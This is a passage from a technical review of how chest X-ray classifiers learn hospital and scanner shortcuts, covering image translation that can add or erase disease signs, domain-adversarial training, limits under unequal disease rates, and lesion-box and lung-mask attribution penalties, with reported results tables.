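| MixStyle | 0.755 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| Zunaed and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.826 | 0.884 |
| The same, trained on the test collection's own images | 0.833 | 0.854 | 0.952 |

All the gains are modest, between 0.004 and 0.042, and much smaller than those for tuberculosis. The uncorrected network started from a better position here, having been trained on two large collections instead of data from one site. The last row shows how much improvement was still possible, though some of it relates to patients and labels rather than scanners.

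### When a translator learns disease as style

Generative networks make the strongest changes, because they can redraw any part of an image. *Computer-aided abnormality detection in chest radiographs in a clinical setting via domain-adaptation* (2020) trained a CycleGAN on 112,120 NIH images and 243,332 from MIMIC-CXR to convert images from each collection into the style of the other. Afterwards, the texture statistics of the two collections overlapped almost completely. This meets the standard of the earlier methods, but it doesn't show that the converted images preserved each patient's signs of disease.

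The training objective explains the danger. Besides penalising a failure to restore the original image on the way back, it makes the translator f minimise

−log D(f(a)).

Here a is an image from hospital A, and D is a second network's estimate of the probability that an image really came from hospital B. This term is smallest when the translated images, as a group, are indistinguishable from hospital B's. If lung opacities are more common at B, they must also become more common in the translated images. The penalty for a poor restoration doesn't prevent this, because f can erase an opacity and leave a faint pattern that the reverse translator uses to rebuild it.

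In the data of Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 1.2% at the NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. If the labels matched what is visible, a perfect image translator from the NIH to Mount Sinai would have to add signs of pneumonia to at least 33% of the images. The real figure would be lower because Mount Sinai's label is broad. In the other direction, the translator would have to erase the signs from nearly all the images that showed them. The labels don't change with the images, so a classifier trained on the translated NIH images would learn from healthy patients whose images show pneumonia but are still labeled negative.

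Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with simulated brain MRI scans. They trained 11 versions of a CycleGAN to convert one type of scan into another. In every version, half the source images showed a tumour, while the share of target images with one ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, a separate classifier detected more tumours in 300 translated test images, both in patients who had a tumour and in those who did not. When no target images showed a tumour, the CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans it translated.

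The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the researchers also had each patient's true scan of the target type, and tumours appear and vanish in the example images. A network trained on matched pairs to minimise the plain pixel difference was the most stable. It still failed on tumours if its training images contained none, so training a translator only on healthy people is not a safe solution.

The effect can also occur in chest radiographs. DeGrave and colleagues' CycleGAN whitened lungs to make images look COVID-positive, and Liang, Huang and Antani (2022), in *Image Translation by Ad CycleGAN for COVID-19 X-Ray Images*, deliberately trained one to convert between normal and COVID-19 radiographs. When two hospitals have different disease rates, training a translator between them also rewards adding or removing signs of disease, even if nobody intends it.

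Balancing the share and severity of each finding in the two training sets reduces that incentive, but only for labelled findings. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) suggests an extra penalty for changes in areas that annotators have marked as diseased. This protects marked lesions but does not stop the translator from adding false ones elsewhere.

Translators can still improve accuracy. *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, a review published in January 2026, reports that generative harmonisation of CT scans raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.12 but also added false textures and smoothed the images too much. Kim and colleagues tried a translator that learns from a single example image. Training took two days, and the results varied greatly with the example chosen.

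### Checking with paired images and phantoms

The direct way to check a translation is to image the same patient on both machines within a short time, translate one image and compare it with the other. The software has erased any opacity that appears in both originals but not in the translation, and added any that appears only in the translation. Radiologists can compare the images without knowing which is which. Average pixel error is not enough, because a small missing nodule barely affects it.

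Paired images of the same patient from two scanners are rare, because the second image exposes the patient to radiation for no medical benefit. CT researchers can avoid the second exposure by reconstructing one scan in two ways, and *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* describes translators trained on such pairs. The nearest equivalent for a chest X-ray is to keep the raw detector signal and run it through two manufacturers' software. This tests differences in processing but not in detectors or exposure.

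Researchers can image a phantom, an artificial body, as often as they like without exposing a patient to radiation. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) contains scans of one phantom from 13 CT scanners at the same dose. For radiographs, researchers could image a chest phantom on each machine with and without an artificial nodule. After images from one machine are harmonised to match a second, the nodule should remain, with the contrast it has on the second machine, and images without a nodule should not gain one.

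*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) observes that validating harmonisation is often harder than doing it. A phantom has one anatomy and no pneumonia, so it is better for testing standardisation or band correction, which apply a known formula, than for testing a generative network. A network that has learned to whiten the lungs of patients X-rayed at the bedside might leave a phantom image unchanged, and the test would then miss the error.

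## Domain-adversarial training for features that do not reveal the hospital

Unlike harmonisation, which changes the images before the network receives them, domain-adversarial training changes the features the network extracts from them. It trains the network to predict disease from features that a second network cannot use to identify the image's source. It requires a record of each image's source, but no marker detector, lung mask or model of the scanner. It works less well when disease rates differ between hospitals, which is also when recognising the hospital most helps the network predict disease.

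### One training step

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2016) divide the network into three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. A disease head predicts the disease from these features, and a source head predicts the source from the same features. The extractor and the disease head minimise

L_disease − λ·L_source,

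where the two L's are the cross-entropy losses of the heads and λ sets how much hiding the source counts. The source head minimises L_source. The extractor therefore gains whenever the source head does worse.

A gradient reversal layer makes it possible to train for both goals in one step. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and placed it between the extractor and the source head. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, when the training program calculates how each weight should change.

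For example, a batch contains images from hospitals A and B, and the extractor reduces one image, of a pneumonia patient from A, to a single feature, z = 0.5. The disease head uses z as the log odds of pneumonia, which gives a probability of 0.62. The source head uses 2z as the log odds of hospital A, which gives 0.73. Both probabilities favor the correct label, and a higher z would lower both losses. The gradients of the losses with respect to z are −0.38 for the disease and −0.54 for the source. The reversal layer turns the −0.54 into +0.54λ. With λ = 1, the sum is +0.16, so the training step lowers z and makes both predictions worse. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −0.11, so z rises.

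The source head's weight gets the ordinary gradient and grows a little above 2, so the head becomes better at recognising A. With only one feature, training has to trade off predicting the disease against hiding the hospital. Real extractors have hundreds of features, so training can in principle keep those that help predict the disease and drop those that only help identify the hospital.

*Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026), a study of elbow fractures, passes images from both sources through the extractor in the same batch. Many networks rescale their features by the mean and spread of the current batch, so separate batches would rescale each hospital's features differently. The study also adjusts λ during training so that the source loss doesn't outweigh the disease loss early on.

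The method was originally a way to adapt a classifier to a new hospital that has images but no labels. In that setting, the disease loss uses only the labelled images, while the source loss uses every image. When all the training hospitals have labels, both losses can use every image.

### Hiding the view of the film

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained only on CheXpert, which comes from a single hospital, so they used adversarial training to hide the view (AP or PA) rather than the hospital. In CheXpert, 2.1% of AP images and 3.9% of PA images have the pneumonia label, whereas AP images usually have the higher rate. A classifier that learned to give AP images lower scores would probably do worse elsewhere.

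Their second network, the adversary, receives only the pneumonia score and tries to predict the view from it. Training alternates between a full pass through the data for the adversary, with the classifier fixed, and a single batch for the classifier. The external test used MIMIC-CXR, with labels from the same software as CheXpert's. These are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Internal AUC (CheXpert) | External AUC (MIMIC-CXR) |
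|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary on the view | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting AP images to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary reduced the gap between the internal and external test scores from 0.088 to 0.008. About half of that reduction came from a lower internal score, as expected, because the view helps to predict the label at Stanford. The external score rose by 0.036, about twice the standard deviation between ordinary training runs, but this result comes from a single external hospital. The comparison with deletion is slightly unfair because deleting 77,117 images left the network with much less training data.

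Janizek and colleagues also used the adversary to test an ordinary classifier. A network given the image could identify the view with an AUC of 1.0 and the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.9997. A small network given that classifier's pneumonia score could predict the view but not the sex, and pneumonia was about equally common in men and women. This test comes closer to measuring what the classifier uses than a source classifier trained on images does. It doesn't prove that the classifier uses the view, because even a perfect classifier's scores would differ between views if pneumonia were more common in PA patients. But with pneumonia rates of 2.1% and 3.9% in the two views, this difference alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51 for the view.

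After adversarial training, the score no longer revealed the view, but the features in the last layer still did. AP and PA images remained separated in those features, along a direction almost unrelated to the disease direction (the correlation between the two fell from 0.197 to 0.008). Training a new disease head on these features could therefore bring the shortcut back.

### When disease and source coincide

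If every COVID-19 image comes from one dataset and every other image from another, the disease and source labels divide the images identically. Features that contain no information about the source then contain none about the disease, and the best possible AUC for a classifier using them is 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues, whose training data had this structure, point out that it rules out methods that hide the source.

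Tuning λ doesn't help. If both heads are equally capable, their losses are equal and the objective becomes (1 − λ)L. When λ is below 1, the extractor lowers the objective by improving both predictions, so it learns the shortcut as if there were no source head. When λ is above 1, it lowers the objective by making both predictions worse.

An adversary that predicts some other trait can still work if that trait occurs both with and without the disease, as the view usually does. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026) creates artificial domains by using a program to alter each pneumonia training image in one of several ways. The second head is trained to predict which alteration was used. If the program chooses the alteration at random, it is unrelated to the disease, so hiding it removes no information about pneumonia. But the network only learns to ignore the kinds of differences that the alterations imitate.

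Real COVID-19 data often come close to the hopeless case, in which an image's source determines its diagnosis. In *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (2022), Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues applied gradient reversal, which they call feature disentanglement, to the COVIDx dataset. All 8,851 normal images and 6,012 of the 6,040 images of other pneumonia came from the RSNA set, while the 421 COVID-19 images came from four small collections.

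They took features from pretrained networks that they left unchanged, and trained a small network on top to make new features. They started λ at 10 and reduced it towards 1. At the end of every epoch, they also trained the source head until it stopped improving, which made the results vary less between runs. The external test used images from Chinese hospitals. The first three columns are for a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and all AUCs are averages over classes or datasets:

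| Method | Internal AUC | Source AUC | External AUC | External AUC, pretrained on photographs | External AUC, pretrained on COVIDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Lung masks and histogram equalisation | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

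Gradient reversal gave better external results than masking and equalisation with all three pretrained networks, though only by 0.03 to 0.06. Adding the masks improved results in one case, made no difference in another and worsened them in the third.

The method can work here even though hiding the source should also hide COVID-19, partly because two of the three classes share a source. Images of normal lungs and non-COVID pneumonia both come from the RSNA set, so a network can learn to separate them without recognising any dataset. The external gain may come mostly from this separation, but the averages don't show how much of it concerns COVID-19. Trivedi and colleagues report that COVID-19 and non-COVID pneumonia became less distinct in the features, as expected if hiding the source also hides COVID-19.

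The source AUC of 0.56 also looks too low. An average of 0.90 over three classes requires an AUC of at least 0.70 for COVID-19, even if the other two are perfect. About 94% of the images from outside the RSNA set show COVID-19 and none inside it do, so ranking images by their COVID-19 score would separate the RSNA set from the rest almost as well as it separates COVID-19 from the other classes. Either the source AUC for RSNA is higher than the average over the five datasets, or the source classifier failed to detect information that the disease head was using.

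### The price of unequal disease rates

Hospitals usually overlap, with ill and healthy patients at each but at different rates. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower limit on the error in this situation. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the shares of patients that one classifier gets wrong at two hospitals, then

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½(d_labels − d_features)²,

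provided that d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. One compares the disease labels at the two hospitals and the other compares the features.

For labels, the square of the distance is the entropy of the average disease rate minus the average of the two entropies, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% and the NIH's 1.2%, the average rate is 17.7%, and

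d² = H(0.177) − ½[H(0.342) + H(0.012)] = 0.673 − ½(0.927 + 0.094) ≈ 0.163.

If the features are distributed identically at both hospitals, d_features is 0 and the two hospitals' error rates must add up to at least 0.163/2, or about 0.082. A classifier that makes no mistakes at one hospital then misclassifies at least about 8.2% of patients at the other, a consequence that *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes.

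Zhao and colleagues say that their bound may not be the tightest possible, and here a much tighter one holds. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any fixed rule flags the same share of patients at each. The rule's error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between that share and the hospital's disease rate. The disease rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.33. Calling every patient healthy gives a total of 0.354, so by this measure a classifier whose features completely hide the hospital can do only slightly better than that.

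The same rates show why 50% accuracy is the wrong target for a source head. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, guessing Mount Sinai for every patient with pneumonia and the NIH for every patient without it would be right 66.5% of the time. Features that identify pneumonia perfectly must therefore let a classifier identify the hospital with at least 66.5% accuracy. If no classifier can do better than 50%, the features have lost information about the disease.

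These limits apply to errors at one threshold shared by both hospitals, not to the AUC within each. Suppose the feature ranked each hospital's patients from healthiest to sickest. Its distribution would be the same at every hospital, and separate thresholds at the top 34.2% and the top 1.2% could classify everyone correctly. But a hospital new to the classifier would have to know its own pneumonia rate to set a threshold.

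Equal disease rates remove the conflict but don't guarantee success at a hospital without labels. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, half of each hospital's patients are ill. The two hospitals' feature distributions match perfectly, but the ill patients at each hospital have the same feature values as the healthy patients at the other. Any rule that is right about a patient at the first hospital is then wrong about the matching patient at the second, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1. The source loss can't detect this because it compares only the hospitals' overall feature distributions.

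The researchers also trained networks to transfer digit recognition from a labelled image collection to a new one where the digits occurred at different rates. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled collection kept improving. Someone with labels only from the first collection would not have noticed the decline.

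### Hiding the source within each disease class

Conditional variants require the source to be unrecognisable among patients with the disease and, separately, among patients without it. The features can still differ between hospitals, but only to the extent that disease rates differ. In the example above, a source classifier could still reach 66.5% by using information about the disease, but it should do no better than chance within either class.

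*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a domain-adversarial design with one source head for each class and another that compares the hospitals after weighting the classes so that they count equally at each hospital. A classifier for pneumonia versus no pneumonia would need three source heads.

If the method succeeds, the same features have the same likelihood ratio at every hospital. The ranking of patients then carries over to new hospitals, but the predicted probabilities don't, because by Bayes' rule they also depend on the local disease rate. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) guarantees the same joint distribution of features and labels only if the disease rates stay the same.

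This assumes that ill patients look alike everywhere, apart from the hospital's traces. The guarantee in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) requires the true signs of disease to have the same distribution in every domain, given the label. That is doubtful for pneumonia. Because Mount Sinai's label was so broad, its positive patients may show fainter signs than another hospital's, and removing the features that reveal the hospital among these patients would then remove some of those signs.

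Conditional training also needs both classes at every site. If all COVID-19 images come from one dataset and all images of other patients come from another, each source head has only one source to predict. The extractor then gets no useful signal about the source and learns the shortcut, as in ordinary training. The unconditional method does not help either, because it would destroy the disease information on the same data. Having only a handful of cases of one class at a site is not much better, since a source head can memorise ten images.

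*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) avoids the conflict by assembling a set of tissue slides balanced by disease and hospital before applying gradient reversal.

### Testing frozen features with a new source classifier

Features can still reveal the hospital when the source head's accuracy is at chance, because the extractor changes along with the head. Suppose one feature is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, and the source head has learned to use it. If the extractor swaps the signs, the head misclassifies every image, although the feature separates the hospitals as well as before. The head may also be too small to detect a complicated pattern.

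To check whether the features still reveal the source, one can freeze the extractor after training, compute the features of images from both sources, and train a new source classifier on them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with networks trained to hide facts about a text's author. The original adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but a new one with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that plain logistic regression could similarly recover hidden attributes. It gives two likely causes, an adversary with too little capacity and hidden attributes that are correlated with what the network has to predict.

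Chest X-ray features can leak far more about their source. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained an extractor on NIH and CheXpert images without disease labels, teaching it to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. In one version, they added gradient reversal. They then froze the extractor and trained a logistic regression to identify the source from the features of 7,000 images per source. Its accuracy was 98.9% without gradient reversal and 85.0% with it. The pneumonia rates in the two collections are too similar to explain the 85% accuracy.

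Bouaziz and Chebouba's pneumonia classifier, trained on NIH labels, had an AUC of 0.780 on the RSNA set without gradient reversal and 0.724 with it. The standard deviation over three runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096. The RSNA images also come from the NIH, so this result is little evidence about transfer to an unseen hospital, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat RSNA as one. On CheXpert, the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800 with gradient reversal, but the test set had only eight pneumonia images.

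Logistic regression can also miss information about the hospital. If hospital A's images all have a feature value of 0, and half of B's have +1 and half −1, no single cut-off classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, but a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours gets them all right. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used a nearest-neighbour check, with 30 neighbours per image.

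One study trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, chosen so that in 95% of them fluid was paired with one sex and its absence with the other. Besides gradient reversal, the study tested methods that split the features into one part for the disease and one for the patient's sex, then penalise any statistical dependence between the two. One method measures dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent. Another, MINE, trains a helper network to estimate how much information the parts share. Rebalancing means showing the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often.

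| Method | AUC, link removed | AUC, link reversed | Sex recognised from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

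Gradient reversal helped, but much less than rebalancing, and adding it to rebalancing made the classifier worse. The patient's sex was about as recognisable after rebalancing alone as after gradient reversal, but the rebalanced classifier relied on it far less.

Sex is not an acquisition trait, but Müller and Berens also added an artificial one to retinal scans. They filtered a narrow band of detail out of images with one diagnosis more often than out of the others. When the link between filter and diagnosis was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.93 for gradient reversal. The neighbour check still identified the filter from the gradient-reversal features 76% of the time. The extractors compressed each image to just four numbers, so a network with a thousand features would have much more room for such a trace.

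## Training the network to rely on the lungs or the lesion

Domain-adversarial training penalises features that reveal the hospital, but it doesn't show the network where the disease is. Radiologists can show it by marking lesions, and software can give a rougher guide by outlining the lungs. Training can use either the marks or the outlines without removing any part of the images.

### Boxes around the lesions

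An ordinary disease label applies to the whole image, so a network can predict it from a letter in the corner. Luo and colleagues tested whether boxes around the lesions would lead a network to rely on the disease instead. They collected 34,501 frontal radiographs of 30,561 patients from one institution's archive. Two radiologists read each image together with its report, labelled nine findings and drew the boxes. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the boxes.

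The researchers then trained two networks on the same 28,673 images. The classifier, a DenseNet-121, received only a yes-or-no label for each finding, while the detector also received the boxes radiologists had drawn. The detector proposes areas that might contain a lesion, then names the disease in each area and adjusts the area's borders. If it proposes a box over a side marker, this counts as an error during training, because no radiologist drew a box there. The detector's score for a whole image is the highest probability of any box.

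These are the AUCs on 2,922 internal test images and on 24,536 PadChest images that physicians had labelled:

| Finding | Internal, classifier | Internal, detector | PadChest, classifier | PadChest, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mass | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Nodule | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
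| Pneumonia | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Fracture | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Calcium in the aorta | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The boxes made no significant difference on the internal images. On PadChest, the detector was significantly better than the classifier for masses, nodules, pneumonia and fractures. It was also better on NIH images that radiologists had relabelled, with an AUC of 0.67 against the classifier's 0.51 for fractures, 0.80 against 0.68 for nodules or masses, and 0.87 against 0.84 for collapsed lungs. For fractures, the classifier matched radiologists on the internal images but was barely better than chance at both other hospitals.

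The boxes may not explain all of the detector's advantage. The detector also had a newer feature extractor and received images of 768 × 768 pixels instead of 512 × 512, which should help most with small findings such as nodules and fractures. But the two networks were about equally accurate internally, so to explain the advantage, the extra resolution would have to matter much more at a new hospital than at the old one. Training a detector and a classifier with the same extractor and image size would show how much the boxes helped. Luo and colleagues also didn't swap or remove any markers, so nobody knows which shortcuts the classifier used. They think the detector still used some shortcuts, since it also did worse at other hospitals.

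Drawing boxes takes much more work than recording a yes or no. However, a detector trained on only 5,763 images beat the classifier trained on all 28,673 for masses, nodules and fractures on PadChest, though it was slightly worse for enlarged hearts, fluid and calcium in the aorta. Adding 179,919 CheXpert images to the classifier's training data lowered its internal AUC for four findings, and on PadChest its AUC for nodules fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Luo and colleagues suspect that CheXpert's software-generated labels and older patients dominated the training.

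They also measured how well each network located lesions on 880 NIH images. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The score is roughly the probability that a correct box on a lesion ranks above every box on a healthy image. For enlarged hearts, the classifier scored 0.08 and the detector 0.79. For nodules, they scored 0.31 and 0.30.

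The comparison puts the classifier at a disadvantage because its boxes came from coarse activation maps. In one example, its map covered only the left side of an enlarged heart, which was the right organ but too little of it to count as correct. The location scores also don't match the classification results. The detector located enlarged hearts far better than the classifier but was no better at recognising them on PadChest, while for nodules it was the other way round.

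### A penalty on attributions outside the lungs

Training can use lung masks instead of lesion boxes by adding a penalty to the disease loss:

L = L_disease + λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)|aᵢ|.

Here mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is in the lungs and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the pixel's attribution, which measures how much the pixel contributed to the score. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an image of a patient with pneumonia has four pixels: two in the lungs, one in the shoulder and one in a side marker. Each network below adds up the pixels' contributions to get the log odds of pneumonia.

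| | Lung 1 | Lung 2 | Shoulder | Marker | Log odds | Disease loss | Attribution outside the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 2.0 |
| Network B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0 |

With no penalty, training favours A, which is more confident in the right answer. With λ = 0.1, A's total loss is 0.249 and B's is still 0.127, so training favours B. The two losses are equal at a λ of about 0.04. Below that, using the marker reduces the disease prediction loss by more than the penalty adds.

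The absolute value keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but the network can still shrink all its attributions at once. If A halves every contribution, its attribution outside the lungs drops to 1.0, and with λ = 0.5 its total loss falls from 1.05 to 0.70, but it ranks patients exactly as before and relies just as heavily on the marker.

For deep networks, the result also depends on how the program calculates attributions. Right for the Right Reasons penalises the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Viviano and colleagues tested this method and a similar penalty, GradMask, on their toy images of one or two crosses, with a small box as the shortcut. Both penalties stopped the network from depending on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best possible accuracy.

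Their own method doesn't need an attribution map. They feed the network each image twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalise the distance between the two sets of features. Shuffling preserves the background's grey values, and because the order changes every time, it doesn't leave the constant trace that a black mask would. A network trained this way learned to count the crosses.

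A network trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds did too, although its attribution maps still highlighted the box. Across the toy task, better maps went with a higher AUC, but Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between the two on medical images. The penalties improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but not, or at least not only, because the maps had moved to the right place. This fits the mismatch between location and classification in the detector study.

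### Background relevance minimisation

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalise a different kind of attribution, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a class score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 whose inputs contribute 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. A small constant added to the sum of the contributions, by which each one is divided, reduces the relevance passed back by neurons with weak outputs. This makes the map less noisy than a gradient.

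Their method, background relevance minimisation, divides the relevance outside the lungs by the average relevance inside them. In the four-pixel example, this turns A's shoulder and marker values into 0.2 and 3.8, and halving every contribution no longer changes them. The program can also give extra weight to the largest background values, so that averaging over thousands of pixels doesn't hide a small marker.

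The penalty has to cover the map for every class. If it covered only the COVID-19 map, a marker could still determine the diagnosis by lowering the scores for pneumonia and normal lungs.

Bassi and colleagues tested the method by adding a geometric shape to the background of each training image, with a different shape for each diagnosis. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, no shapes, and misleading shapes. They also trained networks on images without added shapes to detect COVID-19 and tuberculosis, and tested them on images from other hospitals. All the networks in the table use a DenseNet-121.

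| Method | F1, same shapes | F1, no shapes | F1, misleading shapes | External AUC, COVID-19 task | External AUC, tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| Blacking out everything but the lungs | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
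| Relevance penalty | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.952 | 0.809 |

The shapes had no measurable effect on the network trained with the relevance penalty, and its F1 score was as high as the ordinary network's when that network could use the shapes.

The Grad-CAM penalty failed this test. Bassi and colleagues explain that training can produce Grad-CAM maps that highlight nothing in the background even though the background still affects the decision. This may be because each region of the map also reflects pixels outside it, so a highlight over the lungs may be caused by a marker elsewhere in the image.

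The tuberculosis result is the best evidence that the relevance penalty helps at a new hospital. The training set combined ill patients from one collection with healthy patients from CheXpert, so the source revealed the diagnosis. The external images came from the Montgomery and Shenzhen collections, which each include both ill and healthy patients. F1 fell from above 0.985 internally to 0.566 externally for the ordinary network, and from 0.974 to 0.738 for the network trained with the relevance penalty.

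The COVID-19 result is harder to trust. The AUC for that class alone was 0.976, and the network diagnosed COVID-19 in only 7 of the 1,665 external patients without the disease. But the external COVID-19 images came from different collections than the rest, so the network may have recognised differences between the collections in how the lungs looked, such as contrast or sharpness. Zhang and colleagues showed that these differences can be shortcuts in COVID-19 data. The COVID-19 patients may also have had more visible disease.

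Making one map per class is slow, since a network that detects 14 diseases needs 14 maps for every training image. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this to one or two. If the maps are simply combined, a marker's positive relevance for one disease can cancel its negative relevance for another, so one of their versions adds a second map that tracks only positive relevance. Another makes a single map that explains the log odds of the lowest-scoring class against all the others, so that evidence affecting any class appears in it.

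### Two example maps instead of a mask for every image

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, tried to avoid masks altogether. They picked one good Grad-CAM map, which highlighted the chest, and one bad map from another patient, which highlighted irrelevant areas. They multiplied each map by its image and trained the network so that the result for every other image would be closer to the good example than to the bad one:

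L_expl = Σ max(d_good − d_bad + 1, 0),

where each d is the distance to an example. An image adds nothing to the loss if it is at least 1 closer to the good example.

They wanted to remove age as a shortcut. In their four-class dataset, all the viral pneumonia images came from children aged one to five, whose upper arm bones still show growth plates. They trained a network on 3,200 images in the usual way, then continued training with the extra loss. Test accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and the share of the most highlighted pixels (the top 5%) that lay in the lungs rose only from 0.32 to 0.35.

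Hagos and colleagues suggest that the accuracy fell either because the network had lost a shortcut or because the two examples were badly chosen. They had no external test to tell these explanations apart.

Recent methods still supervise activation maps. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* uses masks to steer the maps during training, so that predictions depend less on what surrounds the chest. *CLARiTy* (2025) builds background suppression and prior knowledge of anatomy into a vision transformer that also locates disease. The Grad-CAM penalty failed in the test with planted shapes, so these methods need a similar test before anyone can conclude that a better map means less reliance on shortcuts.

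Radiologists' eye movements could also help show the network where the disease is. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes GazeGNN, a network that combines eye movements with the image. Recording eye movements could take less work than drawing boxes, but radiologists also look at healthy areas and at markers.

### Compared with blacking out the background

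A classifier trained on lungs alone needs a segmentation network at inference. When Bassi and colleagues removed that step and gave such a classifier full images, its F1 for COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. A classifier trained with an explanation penalty needs masks only during training. It is 70% to 108% faster than the two-network version and has almost 80% fewer parameters.

The penalty also restricts the network less than blacking out the background does. The network still receives the whole image, and if λ is small enough, it can use the heart or the lower edge of the chest when they improve the diagnosis enough. But a small λ may also let the network use the marker. A strong penalty with a tight lung mask discourages use of the heart almost as much as blacking it out.

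Errors in the training masks can still affect what the network learns. Bassi and colleagues used masks from a U-Net, and segmentation software can mistake dense pneumonia for tissue outside the lungs. Training would then penalize the network for relying on the area that shows the disease.

### Differences inside the lungs and the boxes

Lesion boxes and lung masks don't remove a scanner's effect on the tissue inside them. In the four-pixel example, suppose one hospital's software makes the lungs 20% brighter. Network B's log odds rise from 2.0 to 2.4 and its probability of pneumonia from 88% to 92%, although the patient is no sicker. The penalty is still zero because all the attribution is in the lungs. If that hospital also has more pneumonia, the network can use brightness as a shortcut for predicting it.

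Age presents the same problem, because a small child's lungs differ from an adult's in size and shape. Even if training moved the activation map off the arm bones, the network could still estimate the patient's age from the lungs.

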